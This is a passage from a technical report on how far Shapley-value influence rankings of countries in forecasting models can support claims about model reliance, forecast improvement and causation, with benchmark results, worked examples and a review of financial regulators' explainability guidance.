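Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of players matters more than the method for filling in hidden inputs. The clearest example is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct those inputs. On the periodic data, its error is 0.87 with windows as players and 0.22 with joints as players. Each window repeats nearly the same movement, so the true conditional values are nearly equal and there is little variation to recover. A panel with a strong yearly cycle might have the same problem if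 each player were one year of data.

The autoencoder did best on the non-periodic datasets with windows or joints as players, but its advantage largely disappeared with cells. Drawing values from similar sequences was worse than drawing from any sequence in all 15 combinations of dataset and players. That comparison, which uses marginal SHAP values as the reference, is a little unfair because Aas and colleagues designed the similarity method to estimate conditional values. When conditional values are the reference, the similarity method is still worse in 12 of the 15 combinations.

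Even estimates that use the true conditional distribution have errors of up to 0.22, because the benchmark used only five random draws per coalition. The benchmark also averaged the draws and ran the classifier once on the average, whereas standard SHAP software runs the model on every draw and averages the outputs. The two methods give different values for non-linear models, so the error figures don't transfer directly to ordinary SHAP.

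The benchmark also shows how easily a test can penalise a method for estimating a different quantity from the one it is graded against. In one dataset, filling gaps with zeros gives the exact marginal values, an error of 0.00, but the same numbers have an error of 0.25 when compared with the conditional values.

The real datasets were recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking, electrocardiograms and environmental sounds. These datasets had no true values to compare against, so Papillon and colleagues used two standard measures. For faithfulness correlation, they hid many sets of players and checked whether the output fell more when the hidden players had more credit. For PlayerAOPC, they removed players one by one, starting with the highest credit, and averaged the fall in output. The table shows which source of fill-in values did best on each measure.

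| Data and players | Best faithfulness | Best PlayerAOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, model A, windows | Other sequences (0.96) | Training average (0.29) |
| Walking, model B, windows | Other sequences (0.95) | Training average (0.35) |
| Walking, model A, joints | Zeros (0.91) | Training average (0.18) |
| Heart, windows | Other sequences (0.91) | Autoencoder (0.59) |
| Sounds, windows | Other sequences (0.92) | Other sequences (0.88) |

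Faithfulness and PlayerAOPC agree only for the sounds. With cells as players in walking model A, filling with zeros gives the best faithfulness, 0.89, but a negative PlayerAOPC, which means that removing the cells ranked as important raised the output on average. The measures disagree partly because each method is tested with its own fill-in values, so the scores depend on how much those values disrupt the classifier as well as on how good the ranking is.

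One of the benchmark's checks is also useful for panels. Before trusting a conditional method, the analyst hides one player, reconstructs it from the others and compares the result with a copy of the most similar visible player. On the heart data, the networks reconstructed a hidden electrode signal with a correlation of about 0.95, while copying gave about zero. For a hidden time window, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.10. In a panel of countries, a conditional method should likewise reconstruct Austria's missing reading better than copying Germany's would.

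### Planting a known influence

An analyst can run a similar test on their own panel by keeping the real inputs and replacing the outcome with an artificial one that depends on known countries:

1. Choose two countries to plant, one that moves closely with its neighbours and one that doesn't.
2. Create the artificial outcome by adding a multiple of each planted country's lagged reading to random noise. Set the multiples so that the two signals together explain about as much of the outcome as the real forecaster explains out of sample.
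3. Train the forecaster on this outcome and compute the ranking exactly as for the real one, with the same players, background and aggregation rule.
4. Repeat at least 50 times with new noise, then with other countries planted.
5. Record how often the planted countries reach the top five, and which other countries appear there.
6. Run the whole test again with no planted signal.

The last step provides a baseline that published rankings usually lack. If Kuwait often reaches the top five when the outcome is pure noise, its place in the real ranking is weak evidence of influence. The noise should resemble the real forecast errors. When there are many targets, as in Jiao's study, the noise should also be correlated across targets, or averaging will remove too much of it. Gradually increasing the planted signal shows how strong an influence must be for the method to detect it reliably, say in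 80% of runs.

The analyst has to decide in advance what counts as a correct ranking. Man and Chan created data with 10 inputs that determined the outcome, 10 redundant inputs that were combinations of those, and 20 inputs that were noise. SHAP ranked a redundant input first in about 80 of 100 runs in one test and in all 100 in another. That ranking is wrong if the aim is to find which inputs generated the outcome, but it may correctly describe the model, because a random forest can easily use an input that combines several informative ones.

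A simpler version tests only the SHAP code. The analyst replaces the trained forecaster with a known formula, such as 0.5a + 0.2b, and checks that the software returns the SHAP values expected for that formula. This catches mislabelled columns, a badly chosen background and mistakes in adding up lags, but not errors that arise in training.

### What deletion tests can show

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the data of the top-ranked entities and measures how much the forecasts or their errors change. If deleting the top five countries changes the forecasts no more than deleting five random countries, the ranking does not describe what the model relies on. A fair comparison uses the same replacement values for every ranking, includes random rankings as a baseline and repeats the test with at least two kinds of replacement. For example, Zhao and colleagues' signed TempShap ranking nearly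 always beat a simpler method's ranking when the replacement was crude, but lost more often than it won when the replacement was realistic.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because marginal SHAP also works by replacing inputs and so tends to do well when the test replaces them in a similar way. A large change in the forecast may also show only that the model behaves oddly on off-manifold inputs.

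Retraining after each deletion, which Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed for image models, avoids that problem, but it measures how much information a country supplies that the others do not, rather than how much the existing model relies on that country. Suppose the outcome follows 0.5a + 0.2b plus noise, where a and b are the readings for countries A and B. All readings have a standard deviation of 1, and country C's reading has a correlation of 0.9 with A's. Replacing A's reading with its average in the existing model raises the mean squared error by 0.25. If the analyst instead removes A and retrains, the error rises by only about 0.05 because the new model uses C as a substitute.

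## Reading the ranking: model reliance, prediction and cause

A country may rank first and stay first when the analyst retrains the model and changes the background data. That ranking by itself supports at most the claim that the model relies on the country's data. The claims that the data improve the forecasts and that events in the country cause the outcome each need different evidence.

### Does the model rely on the country?

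A high rank supports the claim that the forecasting model relies on a country's data if the SHAP values are computed from that model itself, not from a simpler model that imitates it. The values should also be marginal, because conditional SHAP can rank a country whose data the model never uses above one whose data it does use. Sampling error must be small compared with the gaps between scores.

The credit may still come from off-manifold inputs. Suppose a forecasting model adds 2 to its output whenever the readings from neighbouring countries A and C differ by more than 3 points, and the readings have never differed by that much. Marginal SHAP creates some combinations that trigger the rule, so both countries receive credit. No real forecast has relied on the two readings, although the model would rely on them if such a gap occurred.

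### Do the data improve the forecasts?

Testing whether a country's data improves the forecasts requires actual outcomes from dates outside the training sample. If the model has learned a chance pattern in Kuwait's data, Kuwait can rank first and still have a negative loss-based value, meaning its data made the forecasts worse.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used loss-based Shapley values to test a similar claim about models that predict how pedestrians, vehicles and athletes will move. Developers had credited part of these models' accuracy to learning how people react to those around them. For each prediction, the players were the target's past path and each of its neighbours. Hiding the past path meant treating the target as if it had been standing still, and hiding a neighbour meant cutting its link to the target inside the model.

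The score for each dataset was the largest contribution from any neighbour in a scene, averaged over scenes. On three common benchmarks, this score was close to zero, and a random person or vehicle added from elsewhere scored about the same as the real neighbours. On recordings of professional basketball games, only the real neighbours mattered. Removing all the neighbours from one of the models, Trajectron++, gave results consistent with these scores. The table shows the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths, in units that differ between datasets.

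| Dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| University campus (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The result is convincing partly because picking the largest contribution in each scene tends to inflate the neighbours' score, yet the score was still near zero. An analyst can easily adapt the random neighbour to a panel by adding an invented country with realistic but irrelevant data, retraining the model, and checking how high that country ranks.

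### Does the country cause the outcome?

A model can rely heavily on a country's data, and forecast better because of it, even if intervening in that country would not change the outcome.

A variable can rank highly without causing the outcome, and the most familiar reason is a common cause. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example with three independent variables, A, B and C, that each add to an outcome T and to a fourth variable S. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T. They fit a separate linear regression for every coalition of variables and use the share of T's variance it explains as the coalition's value. A, B and C together explain 75%, and adding S does not increase that share. Yet S has the highest Shapley value, 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each cause, because it is the only variable that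 carries information about A, B and C.

Marginal SHAP on a single model avoids this mistake if the data include all the causes. The regression on all four variables gives S a coefficient of zero, so its SHAP values are also zero. But if A is missing from the panel, the best regression is 0.5B + 0.5C + 0.5S, with S serving as a proxy for A. In Ma and Tourani's example, S has a standard deviation of 4 and the others have 2, so S ranks first despite having no effect, with a mean absolute SHAP of about 1.6, compared with 0.8 each for B and C.

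A leading indicator can rank high because it reacts early. Suppose investors expect country B's economy to recover and buy shares in companies in country A that export to B. A's share index rises before B's output does and ranks first in forecasts of that output. If A's government closed the stock exchange for a month, the forecasts would get worse, but B's recovery would continue.

A ranking can mislead more subtly when one entity influences the outcome through another. Suppose A's economy largely determines C's, C's economy determines the outcome, and the forecasting model uses only C's data. C ranks first and is a real cause, but the ranking assigns A no influence even though most of the shocks start there.

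The error can also run in the opposite direction when the analyst refits the model for each coalition. Ma and Tourani describe a distant cause that sets two direct causes with 95% reliability. The outcome usually occurs when the two direct causes match and not when they differ. Knowing one direct cause alone raises the accuracy of the best prediction only from 50% to 52.5%, because its effect depends on the other. Knowing the distant cause raises accuracy to 82%, because it predicts both direct causes. Its Shapley value is 0.219, compared with 0.181 for the two direct causes combined.

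They also prove a more reassuring result for the same kind of game. If one variable contains all the information another has about the outcome, and the reverse is not true, the first variable has the higher Shapley value. In a simple chain of causes, the cause closest to the outcome therefore ranks first. They call their two counterexamples possibility results, which show that Shapley values and causal roles can diverge but not how often. An analyst who wants to explain Qatar's place in Jiao's lists by its gas supply would have to rule out all of these possibilities, as well as chance.

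### Granger causality

Economists often approach the causal question with a test that Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Series X Granger-causes series Y if X's past values improve the prediction of Y beyond what the past values of Y and all other available series provide. An analyst usually fits one model with X's past values and one without, then tests whether including them reduces the prediction error by more than chance would.

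The usual model for testing Granger causality is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts every series from the recent past of all the series. In a VAR, X fails to Granger-cause Y if all the coefficients on X's lags in Y's equation are zero. These coefficients are hard to estimate in large panels. *Approximate Bayesian inference and forecasting in huge-dimensional multi-country VARs* (Feldkircher, Huber and colleagues, 2021) uses 487 variables from 38 countries, so each equation has 487 coefficients for every lag. The paper estimates the coefficients with a prior that pulls weak links towards zero. The result of a Granger test on a panel this size therefore also depends on modelling choices, such as the prior.

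Makansi and colleagues list three conditions under which Granger causality amounts to real causality:

1. Every influence takes at least one time step.
2. No unobserved variable drives two or more of the observed series.
3. The prediction uses all the information in the observed past.

Country panels rarely meet these conditions. Share prices react to foreign news within minutes, so weekly data violate the first condition. World demand violates the second unless the panel includes it as a variable. A model trained on only a few hundred dates cannot meet the third.

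Loss-based Shapley values resemble Granger's test, but they usually explain one fitted model instead of comparing two. They also average over coalitions in which other entities are hidden, while Granger's test always includes those entities. Makansi and colleagues conclude that a positive value suggests a causal influence if the first two conditions hold, but that a value near zero proves little because the model may have failed to learn a real influence.

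They read too much into positive values. Suppose A drives the outcome, but a penalised regression keeps a closely correlated variable, C, instead. C improves the forecasts and receives a positive value, although it has no effect on the outcome. This can happen even if every influence takes time and the panel includes every cause, so a high score is evidence of a cause only if the third condition also holds.

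### The Diebold-Yilmaz spillover index

Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz developed a related index that measures how much of the uncertainty about one country comes from shocks in others. The analyst fits a VAR and forecasts each country several steps ahead. The forecast errors come from unpredictable shocks, and a variance decomposition divides each country's error variance among the countries where those shocks occurred. The index is the average share that comes from other countries.

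Analysts have used this approach to map links across the world economy. Greenwood-Nimmo, Nguyen and Shin (2021), in *Measuring the Connectedness of the Global Economy*, applied variance decompositions to a VAR for 25 countries and found that the United States was dominant and that Brazil, China and the eurozone were also important. Feldkircher and colleagues found sizeable spillovers in output, prices, interest rates and share prices, and the spillovers rose sharply in periods of turmoil.

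SHAP divides up the forecast, while the Diebold-Yilmaz index divides up the forecast's error. The two-country cases below show how much the two methods can differ on how much country B matters to country A. In each case, the weekly shocks to both countries have a standard deviation of 1, and B's reading each week consists only of that week's shock.

- **Lagged link:** A's next reading is 0.5a + 0.2b plus a shock, and the forecaster has learned this rule. The two countries' shocks are independent.
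- **Shared news:** A's next reading is 0.5a plus a shock, and the forecaster has learned this rule. The two countries' shocks have a correlation of 0.6.
- **Learned noise:** A's next reading is 0.5a plus a shock, and the shocks are independent. The forecaster wrongly uses 0.5a + 0.2b.

| Case | Does B Granger-cause A? | B's share of A's error variance, two weeks ahead | B's mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
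| Lagged link | Yes | 3% | 0.16 |
| Shared news | No | 26% | 0 |
| Learned noise | No | 0% | 0.16 |

With the lagged link, the error in a two-week forecast of A combines two of A's own shocks and one from B. B's share of the error variance is 0.2² / (1 + 0.5² + 0.2²), or 3%. In a one-week forecast, B's share would be zero, because the forecaster already has the reading from B that affects A next week.

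With shared news, nothing in B's past helps to predict A, so the Granger test and marginal SHAP both give zero. The index gives 26% because the generalised decomposition, a common version, allows correlated shocks and attributes to each country the part of the other's shocks that moves with its own. B's share starts at 0.6² = 0.36, compared with 1 for A, and becomes 0.36/1.36 after rescaling the shares to total 100%. The news might come from A, B or elsewhere, so a high spillover index doesn't establish a cause either.

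In the last case, SHAP correctly shows that the forecaster relies on B. The Granger test and the index show that it shouldn't, assuming the analyst estimates the VAR accurately. An analyst who computes all three measures can therefore distinguish between a predictive link, common news and a mistake in the model.

### A study of sovereign risk

Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026), in *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics and Risk*, make one of the most thorough attempts to use Shapley values to support claims about how shocks spread. They study daily sovereign credit default swap (CDS) spreads, the price of insurance against a government defaulting on its debt, for 42 countries between 2018 and 2025. The inputs include the two-year US Treasury yield, the VIX index of expected US share-price volatility, and six indicators they built from local news: geopolitical risk, economic policy uncertainty, trade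 policy uncertainty, political tensions, sentiment about the economy, and sentiment about interest rates.

In the version from January 2026, adding the news indicators reduced the best model's error from 0.98 to 0.80 standard deviations of the spread. The paper also reports that its models beat a simple autoregression, which predicts each day's spread from the previous day's. This is hard to explain because the spreads are 28-day moving averages, so the previous day's value should predict the next with an error far below 0.80. The models' listed inputs do not include the spread's own past values, so the results can't support a Granger-type claim that news improves predictions beyond what those values provide.

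For the SHAP analysis, the January version applied the chosen model to spreads from the same day as the inputs, so the ranking describes same-day associations. The Treasury yield and the VIX ranked highest, followed by local sentiment about interest rates and the economy, then geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty, with political tensions last. The top two inputs are identical for every country on a given day, so a flexible model can use them to roughly identify the date. Their SHAP values can then include the effects of anything that affected many countries at about the same time.

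In the March 2026 version, Ortiz and colleagues examine how different shocks reach a country's spread. They use the Shapley-Taylor index, which separates the effect of each input alone from the joint effects of pairs. For the first section's forecaster, f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab with a = 1 and b = 3, the index gives 0.5 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.3 to the pair, while ordinary SHAP splits the 0.3 between the two countries. Ortiz and colleagues use the index to divide the model's output into four channels: direct repricing of the country's risk, the global financial cycle (US yields and volatility), policy uncertainty, and local conditions.

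They conclude that geopolitical shocks raise spreads mainly through the direct channel, while the financial channel moves in the opposite direction. Shocks to trade and economic policy work mainly through the other three channels. The evidence comes from four events: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Hamas-Israel conflict, the 2024 US election, and the US tariff announcement of April 2025. All 16 predictions, one for each channel in each event, hold.

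Some of the thresholds for passing came from the same Shapley-Taylor values, which makes that score less impressive. Ortiz and colleagues also drew 1,000 new samples of countries, and the average score was 15.9, so the result doesn't depend on a few countries. But every sample contains the same four events, so the resampling can't show whether the pattern would hold for a fifth.

#### Local projections and placebo dates

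A local projection fits a separate regression for each horizon. Here, the regressions estimate how far a series has moved 5, 30 or 60 days after an event. Ortiz and colleagues compared these movements with those after 100 random dates without such an event. The table gives the five-day responses in standard deviations of the spread.

| Event | Direct channel | Financial channel | Placebo dates with a smaller divergence |
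|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine | +0.103 | −0.078 | 100% |
| Hamas-Israel conflict | +0.071 | Mostly within the placebo range | 86% |
| US election | +0.007 | −0.035 | 83% |
| US tariffs | −0.030 | −0.139 | 99% |

Compared with the placebo dates, the divergences after the invasion and the tariffs were unusual by the common 5% standard, but those after the Hamas attack and the election were not. About one placebo date in seven had a divergence at least as large as the one after the Hamas attack, and for the election the proportion was about one in six.

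The local projections add less, because most of them estimate responses of the Shapley channels rather than of the spreads. For example, an index of geopolitical news jumps when a war starts. Because the index is an input to the model, its Shapley contribution is likely to jump too, whether or not the model correctly captures how wars affect default risk. Refitting the model on 500 resampled datasets left the significant responses in place, so they don't depend on one particular fit.

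Ortiz and colleagues also ran the projections on all unexpected movements in the news indicators over the whole sample and found no significant response in any channel. They take this as a sign that shocks matter only in certain conditions, such as crises. That may be right, but the result is equally consistent with the indicators having no general effect and the four events being special for other reasons.

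#### The check that bypasses the attributions

In the last check, which uses no Shapley values, Ortiz and colleagues fit a VAR for each country with five series: the spread, the geopolitical risk index, and one composite for each of the other three channels. A VAR's errors are mixtures of underlying shocks, and many mixtures fit the data equally well, so they drew mixtures at random and kept the 639 that met their conditions for a geopolitical shock and an economic-policy shock.

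All eight predictions about signs and relative sizes held in the typical accepted draw. However, draws were accepted only if they had the predicted signs on the day of the shock and five days later. Over the first week, the financial response also had to be smaller than the geopolitical one after a geopolitical shock, and larger after a policy shock. Agreement in that week was therefore guaranteed. The paper calls this an independent validation, but the check is independent only of the Shapley values, not of the hypothesis.

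The later responses are more informative. Ten days after a geopolitical shock, the risk index was still about 0.10 higher and the financial composite about 0.06 lower. This suggests that the pattern persists once it starts, but not that it describes the shock correctly. Using the same shocks to explain spreads over the full sample again gave effects close to zero.

Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution is "an accounting exercise" and that their checks don't establish causation over the full sample. Their policy advice nevertheless depends on a causal reading. They argue that central-bank lending can help when the financial channel drives spreads, but is unlikely to help when the direct channel does. A finance ministry would need to know how each policy would affect spreads, and the channels show only how one model divides its output.

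### Spillover networks made from SHAP values

The January version also computed the Diebold-Yilmaz index on the SHAP values themselves. For each input, it fitted a VAR to all the countries' daily SHAP values over a moving window and calculated how much of each country's error variance came from the others. It also measured network density, which is high when many pairs of countries have strongly correlated SHAP values. The yield and the VIX scored highest, and the paper calls them "persistent propagation hubs".

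Such a network measures whether an input's SHAP values move together across countries. For a global input, they almost always will. Suppose one model covers all 42 countries and adds 0.3 times the VIX to each forecast, and no country affects any other. The VIX's SHAP value is then the same in every country each day, so every pair has a correlation of 1 and density is at its maximum. If tiny differences between countries make it possible to fit the VAR, the generalised decomposition assigns nearly equal shares to all 42, and the index is about 41/42, or 98%.

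This problem is smaller for country-specific inputs, such as local geopolitical news. Their networks can show when the model responds to similar news in many places at once, as it did after the Hamas attack. To study whether risk passes from one country to another, however, the analyst should compute the index on the spreads themselves. Even then, common news can produce a high value.

### Attribution along a causal graph

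Some recent methods start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose DAG-SHAP in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. It treats the arrows, rather than the variables, as the players in the Shapley calculation. Revealing an arrow passes one variable's actual value to one other variable and leaves the remaining arrows unchanged. The aim is to credit each variable with the effect of the part of its value that no other variable in the graph explains, including any effect through other variables.

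Suppose A affects C, so that C's reading, c, is 0.9 times A's reading, a, plus a movement of its own. The forecasting model is f = 0.2a + 0.5c, both readings are 1, and the reference is zero. Marginal SHAP gives 0.2 to A and 0.5 to C. A method with Sun and colleagues' aim should give A 0.65, made up of its direct 0.2 and the 0.45 that passes through C, and give C 0.05 for its own movement.

DAG-SHAP is meant to fix two drawbacks of earlier graph-based methods. Asymmetric Shapley values never give a cause credit for interactions that appear only once its effect is visible. Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to whole paths through the graph, and the related recursive Shapley value assume that only variables with no incoming arrows contribute anything of their own, so C would lose its 0.05 in the example. Sun and colleagues report that DAG-SHAP is the only method that avoids both problems, produces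 values that add up to the forecast, and uses causal effects instead of correlations.

Like asymmetric values, DAG-SHAP depends on a causal order that someone has to supply. If C affects A instead, with the same strength, the same reasoning gives C 0.68 and A 0.02, which reverses their ranking. The graph can't contain loops, but an analyst can often still represent countries that affect each other by treating each week's reading as a separate variable. Missing common causes are harder to deal with, since the graph covers only observed inputs. Sun and colleagues also say they aim to explain individual model outputs, not to estimate causal effects in a population. DAG-SHAP is most useful when people already agree on the causal order and want to know what it implies for a forecast.

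### Wording the result

The following pairs assume marginal SHAP values with little sampling error, computed on the forecaster itself.

| A ranking supports | The same ranking does not support |
|---|---|
| "Korea's data moved this model's forecasts more than any other country's over these 120 months." | "Korea has more influence on China's growth than any other country." |
| "The forecasts change when we replace Korea's readings with readings from the background data." | "The forecasts would be less accurate without Korea's data." |
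| "The model gives Austria almost no credit." | "Events in Austria have almost no effect on the outcome." |
| "Kuwait received more credit in 2021 than in 2020." | "The outcome became more sensitive to Kuwait in 2021." |
| "Credit for geopolitical news rose in most countries after the invasion." | "The invasion raised default risk by this amount." |
| "Credit for the VIX rose in all 42 countries on the same day." | "Risk spread from one country to the others." |

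## Using the ranking as evidence for a regulator

A firm that wants approval for its forecasting model may submit an influence ranking to a supervisor, such as a banking regulator. An authority, such as a central bank or finance ministry, may instead compute a ranking from its own model and use it to decide which countries, markets or firms to watch.

A supervisor has to judge a model built by a firm that wants approval. An authority using its own model can run any test on it, but its decisions affect entities that may never see the model, and it may be tempted to cite the ranking to justify a decision it has already made.

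### What the ranking can help to prove

Firms and authorities use rankings to support very different claims.

| Claim | What the ranking adds | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sound | Very little | Forecast errors on later dates, a comparison with a simpler model, a review of the design |
| The model uses sensible drivers | A large part of the evidence, if the ranking is stable | The direction of each effect, and forecasts with changed inputs |
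| Entity X's data need careful checking | Direct evidence | The change in the forecast when X's data are wrong or late |
| Events in entity X threaten the outcome | A reason to investigate | Causal evidence from outside the model |

Forecast SHAP values don't use actual outcomes, so a ranking can't establish that a model is sound. If a programming error added 3 percentage points to every inflation forecast, every SHAP value would stay the same, because the extra 3 points would go into the mean forecast.

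The claim that the model relies on sensible drivers is more reasonable, but a plausible ranking is weak evidence for it. Experts expect large economies near the top, but a country can also rank high because its data are volatile or have a trend.

### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules for financial firms requires SHAP. The most useful international overview is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It lists five limitations of explanation methods. All five apply to influence rankings, and each needs a different check.

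| Limitation | How it can affect a ranking | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The scores may not describe the model | Compute SHAP on the forecaster itself and run deletion tests |
| Instability | Small changes may reorder the entities | Report rank ranges from new backgrounds and refitted models |
| Failure to generalise | The order may hold only for the explained dates | Repeat the ranking on other dates |
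| No ground truth | Nobody knows the correct ranking | Plant a known influence and see whether the method finds it |
| Misleading interpretation | Readers may accept a plausible but false account | State exactly which claim the ranking supports |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still see a case for allowing some complex models that fall slightly short of a regulator's explainability standard. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. For models that calculate capital requirements, a regulator could limit their use to certain types of risk or set a stricter minimum for the calculated requirement.

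The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published similar guidance in July 2025. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it recommends that supervisors require insurers to meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems. Insurers could use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values and recognise those tools' limitations. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could choose a simpler model.

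#### United States, United Kingdom and Canada

Many papers on SHAP in banking cite SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced on 17 April 2026. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as practical ways to assess a model's design when a theoretical assessment is difficult. It also recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes.

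The US guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a bank's random forest. It doesn't define "generative", so it is unclear whether it covers large pretrained forecasting models. The guidance is not enforceable, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. The three agencies also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the OCC.

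The main UK text is the supervisory statement SS1/23. The Bank of England's *PS6/23* limits SS1/23 to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. Under the Bank of England's *LIAF01/26* (2026), those banks have also had to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 since April 2026. A model's explainability helps determine how complex the bank should consider the model.

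Canada's final rules, OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, take effect on 1 May 2027 and cover federally regulated banks and insurers. Firms set explainability requirements according to the model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then assesses whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

These texts are written for financial firms. An authority that runs its own forecasting model can adopt the same standards voluntarily, and has good reason to if it expects firms to follow them.

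#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems probably don't apply to macroeconomic forecasting models. For stand-alone systems, those duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex III does not list forecasting a country's inflation or a market's returns. Under a recital in the Act's 2024 text, systems provided for by EU law to calculate banks' and insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk either.

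A forecasting model could still fall under the rules if it is part of a system that scores individual borrowers. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

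### The Bank of England's warning

The strongest official warning about rankings comes from the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), slides that its supervisors presented to banks. The supervisors warned that SHAP and similar methods are likely to mislead users about which inputs matter, and therefore about how the model behaves. They drew on a simulation study by two members of the Bank's staff.

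In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated 50,000 rows of data with 50 inputs and made the outcome a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted four types of model, ranked the inputs with SHAP and three other methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. When the inputs were independent, the rankings were almost perfect. When the inputs had a typical correlation of about 0.20, the median rank agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means identical order.

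These results show that a ranking can be a poor guide to what generated the data. It may still describe the model accurately, because a fitted model may rely on different inputs from those with the largest true weights. The Bank's slides list the top ten inputs from one run, which help to distinguish errors about the data from errors about the model.

| Model | Inputs in the top ten of all four methods | True top-ten inputs in each method's list |
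|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8 | 8 or 9 |
| Random forest | 9 | 5 or 6 |
| Boosted trees | 9 | 5 or 6 |
| Neural network | 10 | 4 |

For the neural network, all four methods chose the same ten inputs, although only four of them were in the true top ten. Most likely, the network did rely on all ten, including six with small true weights, which a supervisor would want to know. The methods could share an error, because they all vary inputs without fully accounting for the correlations between them. Still, the run gives little support to the Bank's broader claim that the methods mislead users about model behaviour.

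Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated inputs and testing how the output changes when the inputs change. Both steps are sensible whichever interpretation of the simulation is right.

### The case for SHAP

SHAP's clearest advantage for a regulator is that its values add up to the quantity they explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) applies this property to forecasts of loan losses, which large US banks produce for their accounts and for the Federal Reserve's assessment of their capital. The loans, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' adjustments may all change between two runs, and the bank has to explain how much each change contributed to the difference in forecast losses.

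Banks often use a "walk", in which they switch one input at a time from its old value to its new one and record each change in the forecast. The change recorded for each input depends on the order in which the inputs are switched. Suppose a bank's loans grow from $100 million to $120 million and the expected loss rate rises from 2% to 3%, so expected losses rise from $2.0 million to $3.6 million.

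| Order of changes | Due to more loans | Due to the higher loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans first | $0.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Loss rate first | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Shapley value | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |

Explaining why a forecast changed between two runs is a better use of Shapley values than most influence rankings. The previous run is the natural reference, so nobody has to choose background data, and the task is only to account for a known difference. An authority could explain a change in its inflation forecast between two policy meetings in the same way.

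Calculating exact values takes 30 runs beyond the two the bank already has if there are five blocks of inputs, and 32,766 if there are 15 separate inputs. If the 15 inputs form five groups of three, calculating the Owen value takes at most 510 extra runs, although it divides interactions differently. Mei and Lin recommend choosing the groups before looking at the results.

The forecast must also run and make economic sense with every mixture of old and new inputs. A new model may need information that the old loan file doesn't contain, for example, and the bank then has to treat the model and the file as one player. Mei and Lin report no results from real forecast runs, so it is unclear how often combining players in this way would leave too few for a useful explanation.

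SHAP also gives supervisors a common format for very different models, but two similar-looking charts may differ greatly in reliability. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, measured how well SHAP rankings agreed across 30 resampled datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.99 for a boosted-tree model but 0.50 for an LSTM. Two SHAP algorithms applied to the same LSTM produced rankings with a correlation of 0.49.

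A third model, which used a network of linked transactions, scored a perfect 1.00, but the SHAP values explained only its final layers. These models detect fraud, so the figures may not apply to forecasting models, but they are a good reason to ask for stability results for the particular model and algorithm, and to check which part of the model the SHAP values explain.

Finally, a ranking gives experts something specific to challenge. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, described averaging explanations of thousands of individual cases from a mortgage risk model and comparing the result with a simpler model. The main drivers were very similar, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. A reviewer could start by asking the developers to justify that difference.

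### Do SHAP's axioms match what auditors need?

*SHARC* (Vadrevu, July 2026) makes a much stronger case for SHAP. It presents SHAP as a way to make a machine-learning model of bank capital fully auditable, and argues that SHAP's axioms correspond to the properties auditors need.

The model predicts an average return and a volatility for each of seven share indices under a stress scenario. A formula then turns these 14 numbers into stressed value-at-risk, a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days in stressed conditions. SHARC divides that figure among the 14 numbers. Vadrevu's interpretations of the axioms are stronger than the axioms themselves.

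| Property | Vadrevu's interpretation | What it actually guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The inputs explain every part of the capital figure | The baseline and the shares add up to the figure |
| Efficiency | No capital remains unexplained | Essentially the same as local accuracy |
| Missingness | An input with a value of zero gets no credit | An absent input gets no credit |
| Consistency | A larger shock cannot contribute less to capital | An input's credit cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more |

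The shares add up to the total being explained, which is useful to an auditor. This doesn't make each share correct, because dividing the total equally among the 14 inputs would also give shares that add up to it.

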